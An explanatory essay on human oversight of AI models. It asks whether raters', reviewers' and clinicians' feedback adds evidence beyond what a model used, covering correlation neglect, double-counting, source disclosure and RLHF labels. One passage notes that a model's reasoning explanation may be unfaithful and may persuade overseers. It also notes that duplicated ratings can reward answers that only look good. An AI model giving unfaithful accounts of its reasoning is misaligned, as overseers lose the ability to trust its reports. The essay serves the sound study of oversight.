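# Telling overseers which information a model relied on: does it make their feedback add anything?

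## When does an overseer's feedback add anything to what the model already had?

Human oversight of AI means having people check, correct or rate what an AI model produces. These overseers include raters who score a chatbot's answers, reviewers who read a model's reports, and clinicians who weigh a model's diagnosis against their own. Companies and hospitals employ them because they might catch the model's mistakes. But an overseer often looks at the same material as the model, and then her agreement may only repeat the model's judgment.

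Suppose a model has to check the claim that a city's new tram line carried 40,000 passengers on its opening day. The model searches the web, finds the figure in one local newspaper article, and rates the claim accurate. A rater then searches for the name of the line, finds the same article, and also rates the claim accurate, so the record now contains two judgments that agree.

The reporter is still the only source for the figure, so the rater's search would have had the same result even if the true number had been 14,000. If the reporter misheard the figure, or copied it from a press release that counted the whole opening week, the model and the rater are both wrong for the same reason.

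The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gave a general rule while asking how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree. His counterexample to counting how many people agree is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. However many followers there are, they add nothing to his word. Goldman's test is whether the second person, given that the first believes a claim, is more likely to believe it when it is true than when it is false. Someone who fails the test is a "non-discriminating reflector", and that person's agreement carries no extra weight. A person who agrees with the first only 80% of the time, or 40%, still adds nothing if the rate is the same for true and false claims. The same holds when neither copies the other but both reflect a third, as the model and the rater both reflect the reporter.

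The rater's work had a little value. Models misread pages and sometimes cite pages that do not exist, and she confirmed that the article is real and contains the figure. Under Goldman's rule, her confirmation adds some weight on that narrower question, because partial independence is enough. But anyone who sees two ratings of "accurate" will probably take them as double support for the passenger figure.

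Suppose somebody had told her, before she searched, that the model relied on this article alone. Goldman describes two ways a second opinion can deserve weight, and she could have tried either. She could have looked for evidence outside the article, such as the tram operator's own passenger table or an account by someone who stood on the platform. Or she could have tested the article's reasons by checking whether the reporter names a source for the figure, whether it covers one day or the opening weekend, and whether the paper printed a correction. She might still have agreed with the model, but she could have noticed if the figure was wrong.

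A second newspaper might not help the overseer, because different news outlets often draw on the same press agency (Enke and Zimmermann, 2013, *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*), so their reports tend to be right or wrong together. If she looks further and finds nothing, a note such as "one source, no independent confirmation" is more useful to the next reader than another verdict of "accurate".

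### Shared and private information

Shared information is evidence that both the model and the overseer have used, such as the article. Private information is evidence with some predictive value that the overseer has and the model did not use. A rater has private information if they have seen the operator's passenger counts, or if they know that the trams are small and ran only twice an hour, which makes 40,000 hard to believe.

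Under that definition, an overseer can still contribute information that the model had but did not use. For example, the operator's table may have been among the model's search results, and the model may have passed over it. The measure in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) likewise counts a piece of information as exploited only if it shows up in the person's or the model's decisions.

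*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines overlap as the share of the cues used by the AI that the person already knows. If a model used four documents and a reviewer had read three of them, the overlap is 75%. For the tram sentence, it is 100%.

High overlap means that the model has little to offer the overseer, but the overseer may still have information the model lacks. For example, a rater who has read both the article and the operator's table has complete overlap with the model and also has private information. For feedback, the relevant measure is how much the overseer can add to the model. Guo and colleagues use one formula to measure added value in both directions. It calculates how much an extra signal would improve the best possible decision, which Amin and colleagues call the marginal value of information. The formula can measure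 what the AI's prediction adds to the information already in the person's judgment, or what the person's judgment adds to the prediction.

Double-counting is treating a model's output as independent evidence when it rests partly on evidence already counted. Economists call this correlation neglect. Amin and colleagues write that people who do this mistake agreement between sources for "independent corroboration", and so end up surer than the evidence allows.

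Over-reliance is following a model when one would have done better without it, and under-reliance is failing to follow a model when it is right. Neither term describes the tram rater, who would have made the same mistake without the model. Teaching people to trust models less cannot by itself prevent duplicated feedback, because a suspicious rater who does her own search may still find the same article.

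Complementarity is a person and a model together doing better than either alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats it as a yes-or-no property that can be established by comparing the errors of the human, the AI and the pair on the same cases. The pair can reach an answer that neither started with. For example, the model and the rater both initially label the tram sentence "accurate". The rater then learns that the model had only the newspaper, looks up the operator's table, finds a lower number and changes the rating to "disputed". Guo and colleagues hold that such gains are possible whenever people have information that the model lacks. Whether people use that information is a separate question.

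### What an overseer can see

An overseer may see the model's inputs, evidence, reasoning or verdict, as well as the claim or patient she is assessing. Fact-checking tools illustrate the differences well because a designer can switch each part on or off. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built an AI fact-checker with a search engine at Google DeepMind.

Input disclosure means telling the overseer which kinds of data the model takes in. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* calls this "feature transparency". A hospital might tell its clinicians that a model reads only the X-ray. A clinician would then know that the model had not seen the patient's fever or last week's blood test, and that she could add them. The same statement holds for every patient, so it is quick to write and learn. It tells the overseer which categories of evidence the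 model cannot have used, but not how the model interpreted the data it did receive. For a model that can search the web, it is close to useless, because "anything online" excludes almost nothing.

Evidence disclosure means showing the particular sources, quotations or data behind one output. The fact-checker that Jain and colleagues built shows two layers of evidence. The search results contain the queries the model ran and the pages that came back, and the evidence list contains the pages it selected, with verbatim quotations. If the operator's table is missing from both, the model never found it, but if the table appears only in the search results, the model found it and left it out. This kind of disclosure would have helped the tram rater most directly. She would still have to think of what ought to be there, because a list of sources doesn't show what is missing from it.

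Reasoning disclosure means showing the model's explanation of how it got from the evidence to its output. The DeepMind fact-checker, for example, splits a sentence into separate factual claims and explains, with citations, whether each one holds. An overseer can use this explanation to find gaps that a list of sources would not reveal, such as a claim the model never checked or an inference from 40,000 tickets sold to 40,000 passengers carried. Goldman's second route depends on reasoning disclosure, since nobody can test reasons without hearing them. But an explanation is also an argument for a conclusion, so it can persuade the overseer. It may also be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't correctly report what influenced the output. In that case, the gaps the overseer finds in the explanation may not be gaps in what the model knew.

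The verdict is the model's conclusion, a label, rating or probability, often with a confidence score attached. It reveals the least about what is missing. A low score indicates that something may be wrong, but not what. A high score can mislead when the verdict is wrong. Jain and colleagues run their fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and discard the runs with a faulty format. The confidence score is the share of the remaining runs that give the most common rating. If every run finds the same mistaken article, the runs will agree and the score will be high.

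These kinds of disclosure are hard to separate in practice. An explanation nearly always reveals the model's verdict, and evidence often does too. A rater who sees a single quotation containing the figure 40,000 can guess how the model rated the sentence.

### What happens to the feedback afterwards

Duplicated feedback does different damage depending on who uses it, and for what.

Often the overseer makes the final decision, as a clinician does after reading a diagnostic model's advice. If she merely repeats the model's judgment, the decision is the same as the model would have made alone, and the hospital has paid for her time without improving it. Double-counting can make the decision worse than the model's own. Amin and colleagues describe a physician who does not realise that an AI recommendation already incorporates key test results, and so adds the same results again. She might then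 treat a patient whom she would only have kept under observation if she had counted the results once. They also describe the reverse case, in which the AI omits something particular to the patient that the physician knows, but she gives it too little weight and trusts the AI over her own assessment.

In other settings, the overseer and the model judge each case separately, and someone else combines their judgments. Jain and colleagues call this hybridization. One form averages the ratings on each item. Another routes each item to whichever party is more likely to get it right, for instance by sending people only the items on which the model has low confidence. Averaging cancels errors only where the errors differ, so *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) treats the correlation between human and AI errors as a key factor in whether a decision-maker can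 gain from having both. Two ratings that rest on the same article are effectively one rating. Under routing, a rater who finds only what the model found gives the same answer but takes longer and costs more.

Disclosure carries a risk when the rater's judgment will be combined with the model's. A rater who works alone might search with different words and find a different source. If she starts from the model's list of sources instead, her errors may come to resemble the model's, and combining the two judgments would lose the benefit of their independence.

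Finally, the overseer's judgment can serve as a label for training or evaluating a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model learns to produce outputs that people rate highly, so the method depends on accurate ratings. Jain and colleagues note that unreliable ratings risk rewarding answers that only look good. In the tram example, the rater's label of "accurate" would reward the model for relying on a single newspaper article.

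In evaluation the damage is harder to spot, because an error that the model and the rater share counts as a correct answer. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, examine a related problem in text-labeling tasks where more than one label is defensible. People who review a model's suggested labels may anchor on them, staying close to the first plausible option they see. If a developer then uses their labels as the correct answers, the model is graded against labels that its own suggestions influenced. A mistaken label also does harm each time someone trains or tests a model on it, whereas a physician's mistaken decision affects one patient.

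### Directed or persuaded?

The more hopeful of two opposed expectations is that overseers who learn what a model relied on will look for the information it lacked. The rater who knows that the model relied on the newspaper article would check the operator's table, and the clinician who knows that it saw only the X-ray would bring in the blood test.

US law reflects a version of this hope. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. One condition, according to the law firm summary Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), is that the software must be intended to let a professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, without relying primarily on them. The Food and Drug Administration issued its current guidance on such software, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), under the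 same law. The review condition protects patients only if clinicians examine the basis they are shown.

The other expectation is that disclosure persuades the rater to accept the model's verdict. She sees only a link, a headline and a quotation containing the figure, all selected by the model and likely to favour its verdict. Looking further would take effort, and the model appears to have checked the sentence already. She clicks the link, finds the quoted figure on the page, and rates the sentence accurate, with more confidence and less searching than she would have without the disclosure.

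The rate at which overseers agree with the model cannot decide between these expectations, because a rater may agree either because the quotation persuaded her or because she checked the operator's table and found the same number. Cases where the model is wrong are more informative. If disclosure directs people, they should catch more of the model's errors, above all where they hold private information that bears on the case. If it persuades them, they should catch fewer errors but do better on the cases the model got right. The effect could also depend on whether the overseer sees a plain statement of inputs, which gives her no conclusion to agree with, or a verdict, which gives her little besides a conclusion.

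## Why does counting the same evidence twice make a judgment worse?

Averaging several pieces of evidence improves an estimate because their errors partly cancel. An overseer who counts one piece twice gives its error double weight, so the other pieces cancel less of it. She also believes she has more evidence than she does, which makes her too sure of the result.

Amin and colleagues quantify both effects with a model in which all evidence comes as cues, which are noisy readings of an unknown quantity. The cues' errors are independent of one another, and every cue has the same precision, defined as one divided by the variance of its error. The person averages the cues she sees. The AI averages the cues it sees, which may include some of hers, and reports only that average.

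### An overseer with four cues

Suppose an overseer wants to know how many passengers a tram line carried on its opening day. She starts from the operator's forecast of 20,000 and has four independent counts. The forecast and each count have a typical error of 1,000 passengers, so in units of thousands, each has a precision of 1. The AI reports the average of two counts.

Without the AI, she does best by giving the forecast and each of her four counts a weight of one fifth. Her expected squared error is then 0.200, which means a typical error of about 450 passengers.

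Now suppose that both of the AI's counts are among her four, but she treats its report as new evidence. She thinks she has seven pieces of evidence and weights them equally. She actually has five, so the two shared counts get a weight of 2/7 each and the other three pieces get 1/7 each. When the errors are independent and equally large, the expected squared error is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which is 11/49, or 0.224, compared with 1/5, or 0.2, if she had ignored the AI.

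Meanwhile, she believes her expected squared error is 1/7, or 0.143. Her typical error grows only from about 450 to about 475 passengers. But the true squared error is 57% larger than she thinks, and an overseer who feels that sure of a figure has less reason to look for another source.

The AI does better if only one of its counts is among hers and the other is new. She still gives the shared count double weight, but the new count lowers her error by more than the double weight raises it, and her expected squared error falls to 9/49, or 0.184. If she knows which count is shared, she can weight all six distinct counts equally and lower the error to 1/6, or 0.167.

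A list of the AI's sources makes that correction possible. Suppose her four counts are 21,000, 22,000, 22,000 and 23,000, which together with the forecast give an estimate of 21,600. The AI reports 22,000, the average of two counts. If she treats both as new, her estimate rises to about 21,700. But the list shows that one of them is her own count of 23,000, so the other must be 21,000. Adding only that new count lowers her estimate to 21,500, so counting the 23,000 twice had moved her estimate in the wrong direction.

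She may know the overlap, the share of the AI's counts that she already has, but not which count is shared. Amin and colleagues write the overlap as λ and split the AI's report into a known part, λ times the person's own average, and a new part with weight 1 − λ, whose error is independent of hers. With an overlap of one half, she would subtract half of her own average from the report, because she cannot subtract half of the shared count. Her average only roughly approximates that count, so the remainder is worth 0.57 of a cue instead of a whole one. Her expected squared error is 1/5.57, or 0.179.

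| The AI's two counts | What the overseer does | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None available | Uses the forecast and her four counts | 0.200 |
| Both already hers | Treats both as new | 0.224 |
| One hers, one new | Treats both as new | 0.184 |
| One hers, one new | Corrects for the overlap without knowing which count is shared | 0.179 |
| One hers, one new | Subtracts the shared count | 0.167 |

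In this example, knowing the degree of overlap brings only a quarter of the possible improvement over naive counting, and knowing which count is shared brings the rest. A general warning that the AI has probably seen much of the same material would therefore be a weak substitute for a list. If the list includes the new count, she can also skip the subtraction. She can weigh that count with her own evidence and ignore the AI's average.

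More followers add no evidence to what Goldman's guru says, and extra overseers who are only partly alike can add only so much. *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State* (2018) notes that when all signals are correlated to at least some fixed degree, there is a limit to what anyone can learn from them, even if there are infinitely many.

### What the AI could add, and what misuse costs

Formally, the marginal value of the AI's information is the lowest expected loss a person can reach with her own information, minus the lowest she can reach with her own information and the AI's together. Amin and colleagues prove that her actual gain follows a simple identity, which holds for squared error and for several other common ways of scoring a judgment:

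realised gain = marginal value of the AI's information − penalty for misusing it

The penalty is the expected distance between the best decision and the one the overseer makes. The net effect of the AI's report is its marginal value minus this penalty. When the overseer already has both of the AI's counts, the marginal value is zero and the penalty is 0.024, so the report makes her judgment worse by 0.024. When one count is new to her and she works only with the average of her own counts, the marginal value is 0.0205 and the penalty is 0.0042, so her judgment improves by 0.0163.

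An AI's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to how much it adds to a person's judgment. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one patient in a thousand. A clinician and an AI each flag 70% of sick patients and 1% of healthy ones. One flag raises the probability of disease only to 6.5%, too little to justify treatment. If the two flags rest on different evidence, together they raise it to 83.1%.

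If the AI's flag duplicates the clinician's, the probability stays at 6.5%. A clinician who takes it for an independent flag will put the probability at 83%, and may treat a patient who is very probably healthy. Double-counting made the estimate in the tram example less accurate by a few dozen passengers, but near a treatment threshold it can reverse the decision.

People also make the opposite mistake of giving separate pieces of evidence too little weight. According to Piccione and Rubinstein's *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, people fail to recognise that two weak positive signals of a rare event add up to strong evidence for it. An overseer therefore needs to know when two flags have separate origins as much as when they share one.

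The same calculation also shows how much the overseer adds to the AI. With its two counts and the forecast, the AI alone has an expected squared error of 1/3, or 0.333. If the overseer also has both of those counts, the AI can't improve her judgment, but her two private counts can lower its error to 0.200. Even if she double-counts the two they share, the error falls to 0.224.

### When the AI does better alone

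Amin and colleagues use the model to ask when a person should have an AI's help if she ignores the overlap between its evidence and her own. When the overlap is below one half, the help always improves her judgment, even if the AI is weak. She counts the shared evidence twice, but the AI gives her more new evidence than old.

When the overseer's evidence and the AI's overlap by more than half, a weak AI makes her judgment worse. If she has the forecast and four counts, and the overlap is 75%, the AI needs more than two and a half cues' worth of evidence before she benefits. Above that threshold, the two together can do better than either alone.

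When overlap exceeds a certain high level, the pair never does better than both of its members, however capable the AI is, and it is best to rely on whichever member has more evidence. This cutoff depends on how strong the overseer's own evidence is, and for the same overseer it is 90%.

In all three cases, a strong enough AI does better without the overseer. Suppose it has eight cues, including three of her four. Its expected squared error alone is 1/9, or 0.111. If she adds its report to her evidence as though it were all new, the error rises to 0.112, even though she has a cue the AI lacks. If she knew which three cues they shared, she could reduce the error to 0.100.

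Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is "ultimately unavoidable" if AI keeps improving and people do not learn to use it better. That is too strong for jobs in which the AI cannot reach some of the person's evidence. At a fixed overlap, an AI that keeps gaining cues will eventually have all of the person's, but limited access to data may stop it well before then. Suppose two of a clinician's four cues come from examining the patient, and the AI can reach only four cues in all, including her other two. At full strength, the AI alone has an error of 0.200, while the clinician with its help has an error of 0.160, even if she double-counts. A better model would not change this without new data, such as from a camera in the examination room.

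If people use the AI's report perfectly, a person working with the AI never does worse than the AI alone, so there is also no case for automation. Amin and colleagues therefore recommend interfaces that separate new information from redundant information, and they suggest training AI systems to predict what people miss.

### Do people really double-count?

The model's account of human behaviour comes largely from a laboratory experiment by Enke and Zimmermann. They compared people who received correlated signals, which repeated some of the same information, with people who received uncorrelated ones. The University of Bonn's *Beliefs lab and correlation neglect* uses this design to teach students how a laboratory can isolate a single bias. Most participants had the computational skills to form correct beliefs, but many approached the problem in the wrong way once it became moderately complex.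 When the experimenters drew participants' attention to the correlation and the underlying independent signals, their beliefs changed a great deal.

That last result is encouraging for evidence disclosure, because a source list also points to the separate pieces of evidence behind a verdict. But *Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation* (Hossain and Okui, 2019) reports a later experiment in which participants failed to correct for the correlation between their signals, even though they were told exactly what it was.

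In each of 50 rounds, participants predicted the earnings per share of a fictitious company from ten forecasts. In the treatment with strong correlation, one group of forecasts had independent errors with a variance of 500. The other forecasts had a lower variance, 265, but 250 of that came from an error they all shared.

In a round with five forecasts from each group, the average of the independent forecasts has a variance of 100, but the average of the correlated ones has a variance of 253 because their shared error doesn't cancel. The correlated average should therefore get 28% of the weight. Someone who ignores the correlation will think its variance is 53 and give it 65%. Hossain and Okui's participants did put too much weight on strongly and moderately correlated forecasts, and in the best-fitting model they neglected the correlation almost completely.

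The two experiments may have produced different results because of what people saw. Enke and Zimmermann directed attention to the underlying independent signals, while Hossain and Okui described the correlation and showed group averages. If this explains the results, overseers would gain more from seeing separate items of evidence than from being told how much the sources have in common. The tasks differed in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

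People make similar errors when investing. Eyster and Weizsäcker (2016), in *Correlation Neglect in Portfolio Choice*, gave people pairs of investment problems in which the same returns were attainable but the assets were correlated differently. A rational investor would earn the same returns in both problems, but participants behaved very differently between the two. Researchers have also reported signs of correlation neglect among radiologists who use AI predictions.

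However, not everyone neglects correlation. *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning* (2019) describes an earlier experiment in which people watched others make decisions one after another. When everyone could see all the earlier decisions, many participants responded sensibly. In a more complex network, a model of naive behaviour fitted more decisions than a rational model did. *Correlation neglect and case-based decisions* (2018) tested whether people neglect correlation because they reason from similar past cases, and found no evidence of this when participants valued lotteries. Double-counting seems to be common when the links between sources are hard to follow, and an overseer who sees only a verdict cannot follow those links.

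### Distrust as a crude correction

A person who double-counts evidence but distrusts the AI does less damage, because she gives the duplicated evidence less weight. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) adds this to the theory, using a model of yes-or-no decisions. The same group of researchers developed the earlier model.

They describe a worker by her awareness of overlap and her trust in the AI. Awareness runs from 0 to 1, and a worker with an awareness of 0.5 treats a true overlap of 80% as if it were 40%. Trust scales the weight she gives the AI's evidence after allowing for the overlap she perceives. With a trust of 1 she applies no further discount, and with a trust of 0.5 she halves the weight.

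For a worker with no awareness, the AI can do harm only if the overlap exceeds 1 minus half her trust. That threshold is 50% with full trust and 75% with half trust. At an overlap of 80%, a fully trusting worker benefits only if the AI has at least 60% as much evidence as she does, while a worker with half trust benefits if it has at least 20% as much.

But an overseer who distrusts the AI in general discounts new evidence as heavily as evidence she already has. This protects her from a weak AI that repeats what she knows, but makes her less accurate when a strong AI knows something she doesn't. Telling overseers to be more sceptical is therefore a poor substitute for telling them what the AI used, which would let them discount only the evidence they share with it.

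Kong and colleagues then estimated trust and awareness from ChatBench, a dataset in which crowdworkers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The workers answered first alone and then with help from GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, both models from 2024. Across the 2,199 pairs of answers analysed, the workers' accuracy rose from 61% alone to 82% with help. GPT-4o alone scored 88%, while workers using it scored 85%. Llama alone and workers using Llama both scored about 79%.

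The workers gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. The data ruled out complete neglect of the overlap between the AI's evidence and the workers' own, but there was too little overlap to determine how aware of it they were. The estimated overlap was about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. In this setting, ignoring new evidence harmed people's judgments more than counting old evidence twice.

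The estimate of trust is open to question, though. Kong and colleagues measured the strength of the AI's evidence by running each model up to 50 times on the same question and recording how often it was right, but the workers saw only a single conversation. Part of their apparent distrust may have arisen because they couldn't tell which questions the model was good at.

A simulation by Kong and colleagues supports the same conclusion. When the AI and a worker disagreed, the simulation replaced the worker's final choice with whichever answer was statistically more likely to be right. This raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points with GPT-4o but lowered it by 1.4 points with Llama. Kong and colleagues suggest that being able to read Llama's answers and judge its reasoning helped workers more than better-calibrated trust would have.

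### When the overseer can see the AI's signals

An overseer who never double-counts can still gain from seeing the AI's evidence. *Attribution and Persuasion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows this for a decision-maker who weighs everything correctly. For example, a radiologist might look for abnormalities in two regions of an image, only one of which matters for the diagnosis. Both she and the AI may overlook an abnormality or be wrong about which region matters, but neither ever reports an abnormality that isn't there.

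Suppose the doctor finds nothing and the AI recommends a positive diagnosis. If she can see that the AI found an abnormality in the region she considers critical, she always changes her mind, because she knows she missed something. If she can see that it found nothing there and based its recommendation on the other region, they disagree about how to interpret the findings, and she changes her mind only if she is unsure enough about which region matters.

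If the radiologist sees only the AI's recommendation, she has to guess why it disagrees with her. She may have overlooked something, and that possibility makes her more willing to follow the AI even when they actually disagree about interpretation. Li and colleagues conclude that hiding the AI's signals can make it more persuasive. But if the radiologist cares only about accuracy, hiding the signals can never improve her decision and will sometimes make it worse.

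A radiologist who sees only the AI's recommendation can make a worse diagnosis even when the AI agrees with her. Suppose she finds nothing in the left region, which she has good reason to think is critical. The AI detects an abnormality there, but it treats the right region as critical, finds nothing in it, and also recommends a negative diagnosis. She would keep her diagnosis if she saw only the matching recommendation, but reverse it if she saw what the AI had detected. An interface that shows the evidence only when the overseer and the AI disagree would miss such cases.

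Li and colleagues also identify conditions in which hiding the signals improves decisions, such as when professionals worry about their reputations. A less skilled professional may reject good advice because accepting it would reveal weak judgment. If nobody can see why the AI disagreed with her, she can follow its advice without embarrassment. Hiding the signals therefore raises average accuracy when enough of the professionals are less skilled.

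Disclosing the AI's inputs can also discourage an overseer from searching for private information when the search takes effort, even if she reasons perfectly. She can judge from the inputs whether the recommendation looks sensible, and may decide that checking further isn't worth the trouble. She would have more reason to order another test or reread the document if she saw only the recommendation.

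### Weak points in the arithmetic

The tram overseer knows how precise each of her counts is, but real people misjudge this. In Hossain and Okui's treatment with weak correlation, a shared error accounted for only 15 of the variance of 265. With five forecasts from each group, the correct weight on the correlated average would be 61%, and someone whose only mistake was ignoring the correlation would give it 65%. Participants put too little weight on weakly correlated forecasts. Hossain and Okui's explanation is that people also overestimate the precision of individual signals and underestimate how much averaging improves them. The published version, *Belief formation under signal correlation* (2024), confirms that participants made both kinds of error.

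The same experiment also tested how people use a summary of others' evidence. After making a prediction, each participant saw the average prediction of everyone in the session, all of whom had received different forecasts. The best response was to adopt the average, which already included the participant's own prediction. But participants still put between 19% and 26% of the weight on their own prediction.

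An overseer with this habit could overreact to a source list. When one of the AI's counts is new, she might recognise the other as her own and dismiss the whole report. Her expected squared error would then be 0.200, worse than the 0.184 she gets by naively counting both.

In the model, overlap is also fixed for a given field of work. If an AI improves by drawing more cues at random from the same pool, its overlap with a given person stays about the same. Kong and colleagues' estimates fit this only partly. Overlap varied by subject, from about 20% in mathematics to almost nothing in moral reasoning, but it also differed between the two AI models. Search engines don't draw pages at random either, so a rater and an AI that enter similar queries may find the same few pages however many exist. Overlap also rises if the rater reads the AI's sources before looking for her own.

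Without a list of the model's sources, an overseer has to infer how much its evidence overlaps with her own, and people do this kind of inference badly. In *Motivated Mislearning*, Bolte and Fan (2022) gave participants two reports on whether they had scored in the top half on an IQ test. Each report had a two-in-three chance of being right, and there was a 50% chance that the second repeated the first. If the reports matched, a participant who had thought she was equally likely to be in either half should have raised her estimate of the chance of repetition from 50% to 64%. Participants generally raised it too little. They were also about four percentage points more likely to treat matching reports as independent when the news was good.

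An overseer whose verdict matches the AI's should likewise suspect that she and the AI used the same source. If Bolte and Fan's result applies to overseers, she will suspect this too little, perhaps especially when the match makes her judgment look good. A list of the information the AI relied on would let her check.

Finally, to subtract what she already knew, the overseer must be able to separate her own evidence into items. A rater with four documents can do that, but a clinician's sense that a patient looks ill combines many observations. She may be unable to list them, in which case she won't recognise the ones that also appear in the AI's data. Like the tram overseer who has only the average of her counts, she then can't subtract the shared evidence.

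Even separate items may share an origin, like newspaper reports from one press agency, and a source list won't necessarily reveal it.

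## Do people use their own knowledge better when told which inputs a model used?

Forecasting experiments test input disclosure most cleanly, because the experimenter decides which data the model gets, gives the person some data the model lacks, and can calculate how accurate the best possible forecast would have been.

Outside the laboratory, people who work with a model often don't know what data it uses. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2023) describes interviews with staff who screen calls to a child maltreatment hotline. A model scores each case from administrative records, without access to what the caller says. The screeners were unsure what information the model had and wanted the software to show how that information complemented their own.

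### Averaging where one should adjust

In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) report three experiments on how people combine an algorithm's prediction with knowledge the algorithm lacks. Participants predicted the demand for a series of products, 20 of them in the first experiment. They could see two numbers about each product, a public feature that the algorithm also used and a private feature that it did not. Demand followed a fixed rule:

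demand = 131 + 1.6 × public feature + 0.75 × private feature + random noise

The algorithm was a numerical forecaster, far simpler than a language model, so the results are evidence about human behaviour and not about what current AI can do.

For a product with a public feature of 50 and a private feature of 100, the algorithm forecasts 131 + 80, or 211. The private feature adds another 75, so the true expected demand is 286. If a participant first guesses 250 and then splits the difference with the algorithm, she answers 230.5, which is worse than her first guess. Any other average of 211 and 250 also lies between them, so averaging can only move her further from 286. She would do better to start from 211 and add what she thinks the private feature is worth. Even if she put it at 60 instead of 75, she would reach 271.

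Now suppose the private feature is 0. The algorithm's forecast of 211 is then the best possible. A participant who guesses 235 and averages that with the algorithm's forecast will answer 223, which is a worse forecast than 211.

Balakrishnan and colleagues call this habit naive advice weighting. A person averages her own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights every time, whether or not she knows something valuable about the case. She therefore over-relies on the algorithm when her private information matters and under-relies on it when it doesn't. The first experiment confirmed that participants tended to do this, and the bias raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

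Averaging is a sensible way to combine two opinions if nobody knows why they differ. The trouble is the constant weight. Suppose the participant's guesses are right on average, with a typical error of 36 units, while the algorithm misses by exactly the effect of the private feature. If she is going to average at all, the weight on the algorithm that minimises her expected squared error is

best weight = (her typical error)² ÷ [(her typical error)² + (private effect)²]

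That comes to 0.19 when the private feature adds 75 units, 0.93 when it adds 10, and 1 when it adds nothing. Any fixed weight will be badly wrong for some products. She can vary the weight sensibly only if she knows that the algorithm lacks the private feature.

Similarly, *Warnings and Endorsements* hypothesizes that people's corrections to an algorithm differ too little between ordinary cases and cases that look unlike its training data. The algorithm is more likely to go wrong on the unfamiliar cases, so people should correct it more there.

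### What changed when people knew the inputs

In the second experiment, with 521 participants, telling people which feature the algorithm used without revealing its formula cut prediction error by 25%. Telling them about the algorithm's training data did not significantly help.

The contrast makes sense if the problem is that people give the algorithm the same weight for every product. A description of the training data may affect how much a person trusts the algorithm in general, but it gives her little reason to trust it more for one product than for another. Knowing the inputs gives her a reason, because she can look at each product's private feature and see how much the algorithm has missed.

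The regression results show how the weights changed. The table gives the approximate weight participants put on the algorithm's prediction, and the rest went to their own prediction.

| | Private feature has little impact | Private feature has a large impact |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs not disclosed | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Inputs disclosed | 0.45 | 0.18 |

Even without disclosure, participants gave the algorithm slightly less weight when they had something important to add, a difference of 0.09. Disclosure tripled that difference to 0.27 and moved both weights in the right direction, down when participants had something important to add and up when they did not.

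Informed participants still gave the algorithm far too little weight when the private feature hardly mattered. The algorithm is nearly perfect in those cases, so its weight should be close to 1, but they gave it 0.45. A participant whose own guess is off by 36 units on such a product would end up about 20 units off at that weight, compared with 23 units at 0.37. Copying the algorithm would leave her with almost no error.

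For products where the private feature matters a great deal, 0.18 may be close to the best weight to put on the algorithm's forecast, at least for someone whose own guesses are about as good as in the example above. But a weighted average always falls between the guess and the forecast. With a first guess of 250 and a forecast of 211, lowering the weight from 0.28 to 0.18 moves the answer from 239 to 243, still well below the expected demand of 286.

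Overconfidence may explain why people who knew exactly what the algorithm used still gave it so little weight where it was nearly always right. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) finds that people under-respond to AI predictions more because they are overconfident in their own information than because they have too little confidence in the AI. If that also holds for demand forecasting, disclosing the algorithm's inputs leaves the larger problem unaddressed, since participants learn what information the algorithm lacks but nothing about their own errors.

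Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky propose letting the AI decide the cases on which it is confident and passing the uncertain ones to people, who also see its prediction. They find that nearly all of the benefit comes from dividing the cases this way, and that showing people the prediction adds a negligible amount. That policy would not work for the demand task. The algorithm has no access to the private feature, so it forecasts 211 whether that feature is 0 or 100, and any confidence score it produced would also be the same. A hospital or company that routes cases by the model's confidence needs another way to find the cases in which a person has information the model doesn't have.

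In Balakrishnan and colleagues' third experiment, the intervention steered participants away from averaging the algorithm's prediction with their own, and towards using only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm's. Prediction error fell by 34%. The 25% figure came from a separate experiment, so the difference between the two is not a clean measure of what this extra guidance added. Still, the arithmetic would lead one to expect a larger reduction, because a participant who starts at 211 and adds her estimate for the private feature can reach 286, which she couldn't do by averaging.

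### Asking for the adjustment instead of the forecast

An organisation can also build this way of thinking into the question it asks. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021), in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, consider an algorithm that makes the final prediction and takes a person's judgment as one of its inputs. The person is usually asked for a forecast. They propose asking instead how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast to account for information that the person has and the algorithm does not use. They call the answer the private information adjustment.

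Asking for adjustments would suit surgery scheduling. Suppose a hospital's algorithm uses the type of operation and the patient's age to predict that an operation will take 120 minutes. The surgeon knows that scar tissue from an earlier operation will slow her down. If the scheduler asks for her forecast, she has to estimate the whole duration, including the effects of the type of operation and the patient's age, which the algorithm has probably estimated better from thousands of records. If the scheduler asks for an adjustment, she only has to estimate the delay from the scar tissue, and might answer "25 minutes more".

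The argument for the second question is that its answers contain less random error. People give somewhat different forecasts from the same facts on different days. A direct forecast contains two such errors, one from how the person uses the public data and one from how she uses her private information. The algorithm can subtract its own forecast from hers to recover what she knows privately, but both errors remain in the result. An adjustment contains only the error from how she uses her private information.

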